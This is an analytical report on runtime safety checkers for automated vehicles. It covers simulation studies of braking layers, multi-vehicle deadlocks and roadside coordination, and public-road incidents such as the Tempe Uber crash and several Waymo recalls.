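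The team also compared its system with other safety layers around the same planner, on 160 of the routes. A layer that braked according to RSS reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, while the full AutoAgent0 system reached 83.8%. The comparison put RSS at a disadvantage because its braking took effect only if it scored higher than the planner's own trajectory on AutoAgent0's scale, which rewards progress. In one scene with animals crossing the road, RSS required braking, but the planner's trajectory scored higher and the car hit the animals.

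These results do not show that the recovery would work in time on a real road. The AI models typically took between four and nine seconds to choose a manoeuvre, and the simulator paused while they did. A car at 15 m/s travels about 70 metres in 4.7 seconds, the median time for Opus 5. The team says its results do not demonstrate protection during such a delay, and that a real vehicle would need a separate, independent layer for emergencies.

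### Checking whether the vehicle can still finish its journey

A trajectory can be free of collisions and still take the vehicle into a closed area or leave it without enough fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the safety check to these cases. Each simulated journey has compulsory checkpoints, restricted zones and a limited fuel budget. Before the vehicle acts on a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It rejects the command if the vehicle would come too close to a collision or the road edge, or could no longer complete the journey. After a rejection, the fallback manoeuvre is to slow down and follow the lane.

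One simulation study tampered with the planner's commands so that the vehicle skipped checkpoints, entered restricted zones or wasted time, and ran 108 journeys with each method. Without a monitor, 44% of journeys succeeded. The rate was the same with a Simplex checker that considered only driving safety, which detected none of these faults because it had no rules for them. With the study's new monitor, 73% succeeded.

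In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback manoeuvre started but was not enough. Of these, 24 were failures of ordinary driving safety, and dense traffic contributed to 21. Tsai and Hariri mainly blame the weak fallback, although in nine cases the monitor also detected the fault late or not at all.

Predicting further ahead reduced interventions. A monitor that predicted one step ahead intervened about 17 times per journey, and 52% of journeys succeeded. When it predicted four steps ahead, it intervened about five times per journey, and 72% succeeded. On journeys without faults, the four-step monitor still rejected 8% of acceptable commands.

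### When stopping is dangerous

When an automated vehicle cannot continue, regulations require it to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this is only the least risky state available at the time and may not be safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle must assess its surroundings before a stop can count as a minimal risk manoeuvre. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that relying on a stop implicitly assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle, and lists real stops that blocked traffic and emergency crews.

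Drivers in fast traffic may not be able to adapt to sudden braking. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s because its checker has detected an obstacle that does not exist. It stops in 56 metres. The driver behind has kept a two-second gap of 60 metres, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs 120 metres to stop but has only 116, and hits the ego vehicle at nearly 7 m/s (24 km/h). If the ego vehicle had braked at 3 m/s², the driver behind would have had more than enough room to stop. Gentle braking is a better response to a doubtful detection, but it does not stop the car in time if the obstacle is real.

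A vehicle that stops halfway through a junction blocks crossing traffic, whose drivers may have a green light and a poor view. A rail crossing is worse, because a train cannot steer and may need a kilometre to stop. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² travels a little over 6 metres before it stops. If its checker rejects the trajectory when the car is 5 metres from the track, full braking leaves the front of the car on the rails. It is often safer to keep going. The checker therefore needs data on where the vehicle must not stop, and must keep the vehicle from entering such a place until the exit is clear.

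On a motorway, the hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but a general scoring rule such as AutoAgent0's can accept a stop in the lane and reject one on the shoulder. A stop in the middle of a traffic lane can score 0.58, which is enough to pass. A trajectory that ends on the hard shoulder loses the points for lane position and then half of the rest. Beside a lane of normal width, it can therefore score at most 0.42, so it always fails.

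The usual defence of braking is that it turns a severe outcome into a mild one, and the physics supports this even when the safety layer can no longer guarantee avoiding a collision. If the car in the Perception Simplex simulations approached an undetected obstacle at 25 m/s and began to brake 21 metres away, it would hit the obstacle at about 18 m/s, with about half its original kinetic energy. From 20 m/s, the impact speed would be about 9 m/s. A low-speed bump from behind is also much less serious than hitting a pedestrian at full speed.

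On average, then, a checker can reduce harm even if most of its stops are unnecessary. If an unnecessary stop does a hundredth of the harm that a necessary one prevents, braking reduces harm overall as long as more than about one stop in a hundred is necessary. The calculation changes on a rail crossing, where stopping can do more harm than the collision it was meant to prevent.

It also changes with the length of the stop. Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle may move off only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. An ISO standard always requires human involvement. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible reasons for a stop and consider mistakes by remote operators rather likely, since operators may have to judge an unfamiliar situation suddenly and with incomplete data. The vehicle remains an obstacle to other road users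 while the operator works out what happened.

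## Simulation tests with several automated vehicles

A stopped vehicle is an obstacle for the next one, which may also stop if it has a checker. Suppose four automated vehicles reach a junction without lights or signs at the same moment, one from each direction. Traffic must give way to vehicles from the right. Every vehicle has another on its right, so every checker rejects the trajectories that enter the junction. The result is a deadlock, in which each vehicle waits for another and none can move, even though all four checkers have worked correctly.

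Two vehicles are enough to cause a deadlock if their checkers plan for the worst case. For example, two stationary cars may need to cross each other's path. The area where their paths overlap begins 4 metres ahead of each car, and each car must travel 12 metres to clear it completely. Accelerating at 2 m/s², a car enters the area after 2 seconds and leaves it after 3.5. The other car could set off at any moment and be in the area at the same time, so each checker rejects the crossing for as long as the other car stands there. RSS limits the ego vehicle's acceleration separately for each neighbour, but none of these limits requires a car to go first.

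A checker that relies on forecasts can make the opposite mistake. If each car's checker predicts that the other car will stay put, both approve the crossing and both cars pull out. Evasive manoeuvres can clash in the same way. Two cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road may both swerve into the empty middle lane to avoid debris, because each checker tested the swerve against the other car's old path.

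### Deadlocks between driving systems

Driving systems can block each other even without an added checker. In *STCLocker*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for these deadlocks in the CARLA simulator, with up to about six automated vehicles at a time. Their program adjusted the vehicles' routes and starting times so that they would need the same piece of road at the same time. It reported a deadlock when vehicles had stood still for five seconds and their intended paths formed a circle of conflicts. The researchers then reviewed the recordings by hand.

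The simulation tests covered Roach, a learned driver, and OpenCDA, whose vehicles can exchange messages. Two hours of testing in each of four road settings confirmed an average of 46 deadlocks for Roach and 48 for OpenCDA. In one OpenCDA case, a vehicle slowed down to join a platoon on a motorway while the platoon's leader slowed down to avoid it.

Randomly generated scenes give a slightly better idea of how common deadlocks are. They produced an average of 5.4 confirmed deadlocks with Roach and 21.8 with OpenCDA. At about 57 seconds per scene, eight hours allow roughly 500 scenes, so about 1% of the random scenes ended in deadlock with Roach and 4% with OpenCDA. OpenCDA's vehicles can communicate, but this evidently did not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's fixed cooperation rules are sensitive to the order in which the vehicles make decisions.

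### ARGUS in every vehicle

*CoLMDriver* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces InterDrive, a benchmark for testing several automated vehicles together. It also runs in CARLA, and the vehicles' paths largely overlap by design. Its ten scenario types cover crossing junctions, merging and changing lanes.

A group at Fudan University has used it to test ARGUS, the layer with which Wang and colleagues had protected one vehicle at a time. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, put ARGUS into every automated vehicle and compared it with their new system, CoSafe, which coordinates the vehicles from the roadside. They used 46 routes, each with two to eight automated vehicles as well as background traffic, pedestrians and cyclists. They ran every experiment five times and report averages. These are the results for the three driving systems that ARGUS supports, where success means that all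 the automated vehicles on a route finished without a violation:

| Driving system | Protection | Routes completed successfully | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | None | 50% | 21 | 4 |
| TCP | ARGUS | 67% | 10 | 6 |
| TCP | CoSafe | 83% | 2 | 1 |
| UniAD | None | 13% | 142 | 9 |
| UniAD | ARGUS | 33% | 25 | 18 |
| UniAD | CoSafe | 54% | 12 | 2 |
| VAD | None | 13% | 133 | 1 |
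| VAD | ARGUS | 28% | 26 | 16 |
| VAD | CoSafe | 57% | 6 | 5 |

ARGUS cut collisions by almost 80% in total, from 296 to 61, but deadlocks rose from 14 to 40. With VAD, there was about one deadlock for every three routes. A likely reason for the deadlocks is that ARGUS treats anyone on a collision course as though they were the vehicle ahead. When two ARGUS vehicles meet at a junction, each may wait for the other to move.

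Some of the extra deadlocks are probably a by-product of preventing crashes, as with AutoAgent0's braking. ARGUS prevented about nine collisions for every deadlock it added, which is worthwhile if the vehicles stop where they can safely stay. But the vehicles also covered less of their routes. With VAD, the average share covered fell from 97% to 79%.

On recordings of the unprotected VAD vehicles, ARGUS and CoSafe both raised the alarm before 99% of the violations. ARGUS still had 26 collisions to CoSafe's 6, so the difference must come mainly from what happened after the alarm.

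### How the roadside coordinator works

CoSafe moves the decision from the vehicles to a roadside unit, a computer with its own sensors and a radio link to the vehicles nearby. At each time step it works as follows:

1. Each automated vehicle sends its position, heading, speed and planned trajectory, together with a processed overhead view of its surroundings. The roadside unit merges these views with its own and predicts how everyone else will move over the next three seconds. For the automated vehicles it uses the plans they have sent.
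2. The unit tests for four hazards: the three that ARGUS looks for (collisions, ignored stop signals and needless standstills) and deadlocks. To find a deadlock, it looks for a circle of waiting vehicles, using the paths that they intended to take just before they stopped.
3. For each vehicle in danger, the unit generates candidate trajectories from a library of typical manoeuvres and adds one that simply brakes. It discards any moving candidate that leaves the road or would hit a road user outside the group it is about to redirect.
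4. The unit searches for the cheapest combination in which no two of the new trajectories conflict. A trajectory costs more if it strays from the vehicle's intended route or passes close to others, and braking costs the most. If no combination works, all the vehicles in the group brake.
5. When two vehicles' paths cross, the one that would reach the shared area first gets priority. The unit remembers this order in later time steps, so the vehicles don't keep swapping roles.
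6. The redirected vehicles follow the trajectories they receive. The others carry on with their own plans.

At the four-way junction, this breaks the circle because one computer decides who goes first and tells everyone else to wait.

The last resort is weaker than the other options because the unit keeps the braking trajectory available even if it would lead to a collision. AutoAgent0 similarly brakes as a last resort without testing that option first. The design is meant to keep the whole scene free of the four hazards, provided that perception and predictions are accurate and vehicles follow their trajectories closely. Wang and colleagues offer experimental evidence that it does so, but no proof.

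### Results with seven driving systems

CoSafe also worked with four systems that ARGUS does not support. Autoware is a conventional system with separate perception and planning modules, and LMDrive uses a language model. The vehicles in the other two, CoDriving and CoLMDriver, already cooperate by sharing sensor data or negotiating. Across all seven systems, collisions fell from 371 to 30, deadlocks from 56 to 18, stalls from 53 to 12, and failures to obey a stop signal from 12 to zero.

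Autoware is the clearest example of a system that drives cautiously but does not coordinate its vehicles. Without CoSafe, it had 2 collisions and 21 deadlocks, and its vehicles covered 45% of their routes on average. With CoSafe, it had no collisions and 3 deadlocks, and average route coverage rose to 82%.

The paper's main result, an average improvement of 70% in driving score, depends heavily on the weakest systems. VAD's score rose by 165%, while CoLMDriver, initially the best of the seven, improved its score by 14% and its success rate from 72% to 80%. The results also do not show how much the five repetitions differed, so small differences between systems mean little.

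Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of CoSafe to see which ones mattered, using TCP as the driving system:

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP without protection | 50% | 21 | 4 |
| Full CoSafe | 83% | 2 | 1 |
| No data from the vehicles, only roadside sensors | 54% | 14 | 5 |
| No tests for deadlocks and stalls | 61% | 2 | 9 |
| Each vehicle gets its own best trajectory | 48% | 82 | 1 |
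| Vehicles choose in order of arrival | 76% | 18 | 2 |
| Vehicles in conflict brake for a random time | 63% | 26 | 8 |

When each vehicle in danger got the trajectory that was best for it alone, collisions rose to nearly four times the unprotected level. The vehicles had the same shared perception and hazard tests as in the full system. Each new trajectory avoided the rest of the traffic, but nothing ensured that the new trajectories were compatible with each other.

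CoSafe penalizes braking more than any other option and relies on the joint search to keep redirected vehicles apart. Without that search, the vehicles nearly always kept moving, covering 99% of their routes with only one deadlock, but they often drove into each other. ARGUS, which was built to act alone, had 10 collisions with the same driving system. CoSafe's 82 collisions therefore show that it depends on joint selection, and they do not measure how dangerous single-vehicle checkers are.

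The version without the deadlock and stall tests is closer to a set of ordinary checkers. It avoided as many collisions as the full system but had nine deadlocks, more than twice as many as TCP without protection.

Perception also accounts for a good part of the improvement. With only the roadside sensors, there were 14 collisions instead of 2, so some of CoSafe's advantage over ARGUS must come from sensing around corners rather than from joint decisions.

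### Dependence on the roadside unit

CoSafe takes about 80 milliseconds on average to assess a scene and choose new trajectories. The fastest of the seven driving systems took 169 milliseconds to plan on the same hardware, so computing time is not the main obstacle. However, CoSafe also depends on messages, which the main experiments assumed would arrive promptly.

In a separate test with TCP, Wang and colleagues delayed or dropped messages from the roadside unit to the vehicles. Collisions rose from 2 to 5 with a delay of 250 milliseconds, and to 6 with a delay of 500 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres. With the longer delay, 67% of routes succeeded, the same as with ARGUS. When 30% of the messages were lost, there were 3 collisions and 76% of routes succeeded.

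These faults were mild. If messages are lost independently, the chance of losing four in a row is only 0.8%. But when a large lorry blocks the signal or the roadside unit breaks down, all messages may be lost for several seconds. A vehicle that receives no messages follows its own plan, even if the unit has just found that plan unsafe. The test also did not disrupt messages from the vehicles to the unit, which the unit needs for a complete view of the scene.

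CoSafe still helped when TCP, UniAD and LMDrive drove together on the same routes. Collisions fell from 51 to 9 and deadlocks from 6 to 2, though only 52% of routes succeeded. Every automated vehicle in these tests was connected and followed CoSafe's instructions. On a real road, manufacturers would have to let someone else's computer override their vehicles. An error in that computer could misdirect several vehicles at once, and the vehicles don't check the trajectories they receive.

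Wang and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- The results depend on the quality of the shared perception and the predictions. All seven driving systems used the same software to produce the overhead views, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves open how well different manufacturers' data would fit together.
- CoSafe tests for four hazards. It does not cover illegal U-turns, for example, or faults in sensors and brakes.
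- It cannot make a vehicle reverse. If vehicles are already too close together to drive forward, it stops them all. This is the main reason why some deadlocks remained, and why VAD had more of them with CoSafe than without protection.

All of this evidence comes from one benchmark that deliberately places vehicles in conflict. It shows that separately protected vehicles can block each other and that a coordinator can prevent much of this in simulation. It does not show how often either would happen in ordinary traffic.

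### Coordination between the vehicles

CoLMDriver instead has language models in the vehicles exchange messages about who should go first, while a faster planner keeps driving. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, 80% of InterDrive routes succeeded, compared with 72% for a method based on ordinary traffic rules. When messages were not limited to vehicles whose paths might conflict, the vehicles kept stopping and covered only about 10% of their routes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, CoLMDriver without CoSafe still had 18 collisions and 7 deadlocks.

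A fixed protocol is easier to analyse. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) presents one that determines which vehicle has precedence, and proves that it keeps all vehicles safe in any traffic. The proof that every vehicle will make progress holds only in sparse traffic, and both proofs require every vehicle to use the protocol. *A-DRIVE* (2022) points out that connected vehicles following a cooperative protocol can still deadlock after a failure of control, communication or positioning, and proposes a procedure for getting them moving again.

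### The freezing robot problem

Human drivers and pedestrians don't follow a vehicle protocol, so a checker has to predict their movements. In dense traffic, this can leave the ego vehicle with no path that passes the check. In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the same difficulty for robots in crowds as the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists.

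The obvious explanation is that uncertain predictions spread out like Fraichard's growing reachable sets, in which case better predictions should cure the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that they cannot:

1. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk.
2. If it treats those paths as fixed, it can use only the space that they leave free.
3. Each additional person takes up more of that space, so the best remaining path can only get worse.
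4. In a dense enough crowd, no acceptable path remains. Adding uncertainty to the predictions blocks still more space.

Three people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, but they will usually make one for someone coming the other way. A planner that predicts each person's path separately, without considering how they will respond to the robot, cannot find a path that requires them to move aside.

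Trautman considers two ways of including this response. The robot could assume that people will give way to whatever it does, but such a robot would be aggressive and possibly dangerous. Trautman instead predicts everyone's movements jointly and treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. The method starts with separate predictions and reduces the probability of any combination in which two paths come close at the same time. For two people, or a person and the robot, at a distance d, it multiplies the probability by

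1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at three times that distance. The most probable combination is one in which everyone adjusts a little, and the robot follows its own part of it. If somebody fails to make room, new observations gradually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

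Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). Their robot had to travel six metres through the crowd, and it completed 488 runs over about three months. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. At densities of nearly one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot for every method, which probably influenced the crowd.

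*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) is designed to keep the robot out of such situations by predicting where it could get stuck among pedestrians and steering it around that area. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging indoor scenarios. A car in a lane has much less freedom to go around a crowd.

Joint prediction is also harder to use in a car's checker than in a slow robot's. A robot at walking pace can move forward slightly, see whether people make room, and stop within a step if they don't. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before it responds, so its checker would have to assume that other drivers will make room well before it could detect whether they do.

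## What crashes, recalls and stalled vehicles on public roads show

Public roads combine the conditions that the simulations tested separately or left out. But they are harder to learn from, because companies rarely disclose whether a checker was running when something went wrong, let alone whether it approved the trajectory. Even SafetyNet's road test results don't include a collision count.

Trajectory checkers usually test whether a planned path stays within physical limits, obeys traffic rules, avoids other road users and keeps a safe following distance. An outsider can use the official account of an incident to judge whether these tests would have rejected what the vehicle did. This can reveal a gap in a type of check, but it is not evidence that a particular company's checker failed.

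Most of the official accounts come from the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and requires manufacturers to report recalls. Manufacturers write these reports themselves, often in only a few sentences. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update and covers every vehicle that ran the faulty version, so the number of vehicles recalled reflects the size of the fleet, not the number of failures.

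### What companies say about their checkers

NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated vehicles, calls its safety system Halos. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows a learned driving model alongside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning. "Safety guardrails" send either the learned model's validated plan or a fallback plan to the vehicle's controls. In 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions and listed automatic emergency braking among the safety features. It also reported that the underlying operating system complies with ISO 26262 at level D, but this compliance does not show that the driving rules are adequate.

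The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car to use NVIDIA's full driving software, and NVIDIA describes it as having a "parallel classical safety stack" alongside the learned one. The CLA's system is driver assistance, which the driver has to supervise. If such cars rarely crash, the reason may be the driver's supervision rather than the safety stack.

NVIDIA has published more detail about an earlier checker, Safety Force Field. Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, explains that it can veto and correct the decisions of the main driving system:

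1. For every vehicle or other object it perceives, it simulates a "safety procedure" that would bring that object to a stop, such as braking in a straight line.
2. It works out the space that each object would sweep through while stopping, and when.
3. If two of these volumes overlap, there is a risk of collision and the checker acts.
4. It chooses the braking and steering that disturb the planner's intention least while being at least as safe as the safety procedure. This can include steering onto the hard shoulder.

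Ng calls the method provably safe if all road users comply with it and if perception and control stay within their design margins. This is close to the result that the RSS paper called "utopia". Suppose a car is waiting in a side road. Its safety procedure is to stay where it is, so it claims hardly any space. It then pulls out 10 metres in front of an automated vehicle travelling at 15 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², the automated vehicle needs 14 metres to stop, so it hits the car if it has no room to steer.

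Mobileye says it believes that any automated vehicle following the five rules of RSS "will never cause an accident", but as the proofs showed, this claim depends on how RSS assigns blame. The company's later safety goals are more modest. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires the whole system to fail no more often than human drivers do and to eliminate unreasonable risk. It also calls for the company to be open about how it separates reasonable from unreasonable risk. Mobileye does not yet have its own robotaxi service to test these goals, but it plans to launch one in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*).

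Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, makes the most direct claim about trajectory checking in driverless vehicles already in service. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the learned planner's trajectories. It is unclear how separate the layer is. One large model fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories and produces signals for validating them. Waymo trains smaller models with a similar structure to run in the car. If the validation layer relies on those signals, the same error could cause the planner to produce an unsafe trajectory and the layer to approve it. Waymo may also have independent checks that it hasn't described.

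None of these descriptions includes the number of trajectories that a checker rejected, or the number of crashes that followed an approval.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an experimental driving system, and Herzberg was outside a pedestrian crossing, according to the abstract of NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

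The Uber SUV's sensors detected the pedestrian. Just Auto reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and that its prediction of her path varied. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system recognised that a bicycle was moving into its path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to avoid it by braking safely.

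Uber's system then suppressed any planned braking for one second while alerting the safety driver, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber's engineers had added this feature, called "action suppression", to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. The preliminary findings differed. They recorded Uber's statement that emergency braking was disabled under computer control, and described the system as not designed to alert the driver.

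A one-second delay in braking can greatly increase the impact speed. Suppose a car at 17 m/s is 1.2 seconds from hitting someone, and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. If it starts braking at once, at 7 m/s², it hits the person at about 7 m/s. If it waits a second first, it hits them at the full 17 m/s. Uber's engineers had a reason to use a filter, since needless hard braking is also dangerous, but the filter delayed braking even when the alarm was true.

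Whether a checker would have helped depends on the source of its predictions. If it had used the planner's classification, it would have predicted that a "vehicle" would continue along its lane, and would probably have approved the trajectory. A checker that calculated a reachable set for objects of any type on the road would probably have rejected the trajectory earlier, but its braking command would also have needed to bypass the one-second delay.

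The NTSB blamed more than the software. According to TTNews, the probable and contributing causes included the safety driver's inattention, Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, and the pedestrian's crossing at night, probably while impaired by drugs.

### The pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. It damaged the vehicle but hurt nobody. Waymo recalled all 672 vehicles that could drive without a human. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions that together made such a collision possible:

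- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the vehicle keep away.

The report does not define the damage score, but its name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. A vehicle needs some such estimate to avoid braking for harmless objects such as plastic bags. Here the score was wrong. The map was also incomplete, and a complete one might have kept the vehicle away from the pole despite that error.

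The vehicle was about to drive into a solid object at low speed, which a collision check is meant to prevent. But a check that ignored objects with a low damage score would have allowed the manoeuvre, and so would a check for leaving the road, if it used the same map. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex, which does not classify objects, would have had a good chance of stopping the vehicle, but it would also stop more often for harmless objects. Waymo corrected the software and the map within about two weeks.

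### School buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a failure caused by the combination of two sensible features. Waymo had designed its vehicles not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, which caused no trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. In some vehicles waiting at a school bus, the software then determined that the vehicle was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

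Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions. It updated the vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo reported that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional throughout.

That may be true, but it also means a collision check had no reason to reject the trajectory. No child was in the vehicle's path, and the trajectory was physically easy and clear of other traffic. The law requires drivers to stop to protect children they cannot yet see. A checker with a simple rule, "stay still while the stop arm is out", would have caught the mistake. It would also have kept working when Waymo changed the prediction software, which is a good reason to have one. But the designers would have had to include that rule and give it priority over the rule about blocking buses.

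A safety checker can apply a correct rule and still reach the wrong result if its facts are wrong. On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, a Waymo vehicle in Austin was the first to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also illegally passed the bus during the same stop. A checker that trusted the worker's answer would have let the Waymo vehicle go.

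In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the December recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a site with no named author, adds that the total number of incidents is not public and that Waymo reports no citations since March.

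The update may have made incidents less frequent even though most of them happened after it. Waymo completed it about eight weeks after the first known incident, and up to about 35 school weeks have passed since then. Even if the update had prevented three-quarters of the incidents, the later ones could still slightly outnumber the earlier ones. It clearly didn't prevent them all, and a lack of citations is weak evidence that the vehicles now always stop, because the police don't see every violation.

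### Flooded roads and closed lanes

A checker may also have no rule for a hazard that the vehicle has detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, lists loss of control as a possible result of driving into floodwater.

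Slowing down is a natural compromise for a vehicle that is unsure, but it works for a large puddle and not for a flood. The usual tests might not have done better, because they look for overlap with other road users, which water is not, and the trajectory itself was gentle. A checker would need a rule about water depth and a sensor that can estimate it. It would also have to act early, since a car at 40 mph needs about 36 metres to stop on typical wet asphalt, compared with 22 on dry.

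As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its vehicles away from faster roads that were likely to flood. These measures did not change how the vehicles respond to water. They resemble the small operating domains that Koopman and colleagues proposed, and both depend on someone choosing the right domain in advance.

Closed freeway lanes have proved harder for Waymo to deal with. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, the company lists 13 cases:

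- On 11 April 2026, one vehicle in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April.
- On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

Waymo attributes the Bay Area cases to a failure to recognise the construction zone, too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Under the second explanation, one protective function leads the vehicle into another danger. A system that mainly checks for collisions rates an empty closed lane as safer than a busy open one. If the workers and machines are 300 metres further on, a vehicle at 25 m/s takes 12 seconds to reach them, so a check of a five-second trajectory would not cover them. A traffic-rule check would have rejected the trajectory if it had recognised the cones or the sign.

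All 13 cases happened on three days. Vehicles with identical software can repeat the same mistake at the same roadworks, whereas human drivers make mistakes more or less independently. Even a fleet with a low average error rate per mile can therefore have a night when much of the fleet in one area goes wrong. Adding the same checker to each vehicle would not prevent this if the checker's rules had the same gap as the driving software.

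Waymo updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its robotaxis from the state's freeways. The department said that three vehicles had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). It called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

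Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet, and says that some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals. The Machine Record mentions a report with a lower figure of 3,871. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy for it.

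A police officer's signal normally overrides the traffic light. A checker that tests only whether the light is green, the junction is empty and the trajectory stays within the speed limit would approve driving through while an officer is holding up a hand to stop the car. Designers can add hand signals to the rules, but then the checker has to interpret gestures, which probably requires a learned component. With that component, the checker would lose some of the simplicity that made it possible to verify.

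### Harm from pulling over and standing still

Pulling over and stopping are the usual ways to make a vehicle safe, and both have gone wrong in San Francisco. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a crash, when it would have been safer to stay still, and dragged a pedestrian along the road.

Most proofs about checkers do not cover this situation because they start from a safe state. An overlap test likewise depends on the vehicle and the person being apart at the start. After a collision, a checker needs a different rule, such as forbidding any movement until the vehicle or a remote worker has established where the person is. That rule would sometimes leave a vehicle blocking a lane after a minor bump, but this is a small drawback.

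In December 2025, Waymo vehicles stalled in San Francisco during a power cut. A stationary vehicle passes almost every trajectory check because it breaks no speed limit and will not run into anyone. Of the checkers tested in simulation, ARGUS and CoSafe checked for needless standstills, but detecting one helps only if the vehicle then has a safe way to move.

A power cut can affect many vehicles at once. If 100 stalled vehicles each request help, as the one in Austin did, and ten remote workers need 30 seconds for each request, the last vehicles wait four and a half minutes before anyone looks at them. A fleet that easily handles occasional stops can therefore still obstruct a city when one cause stops many vehicles at once.

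### Crash rates of whole fleets

A collection of failures doesn't show how common they are, which requires the crash rate of a whole fleet and a fair comparison with human drivers. In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its vehicles had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver and that they have serious-injury crashes less than a tenth as often as human drivers do. If that is even roughly right, the benefit is large, and the recalls should be weighed against it. Most of the recalls involved no reported injuries.

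The announcement gives no method for the comparison, and the method affects the result. Waymo decides where and in what weather its vehicles drive, so the human figure should come from similar roads and conditions. Both figures should also include the same kinds of crash, since a company may record minor bumps that human drivers never report. This is less of a problem for serious injuries, which are harder to overlook.

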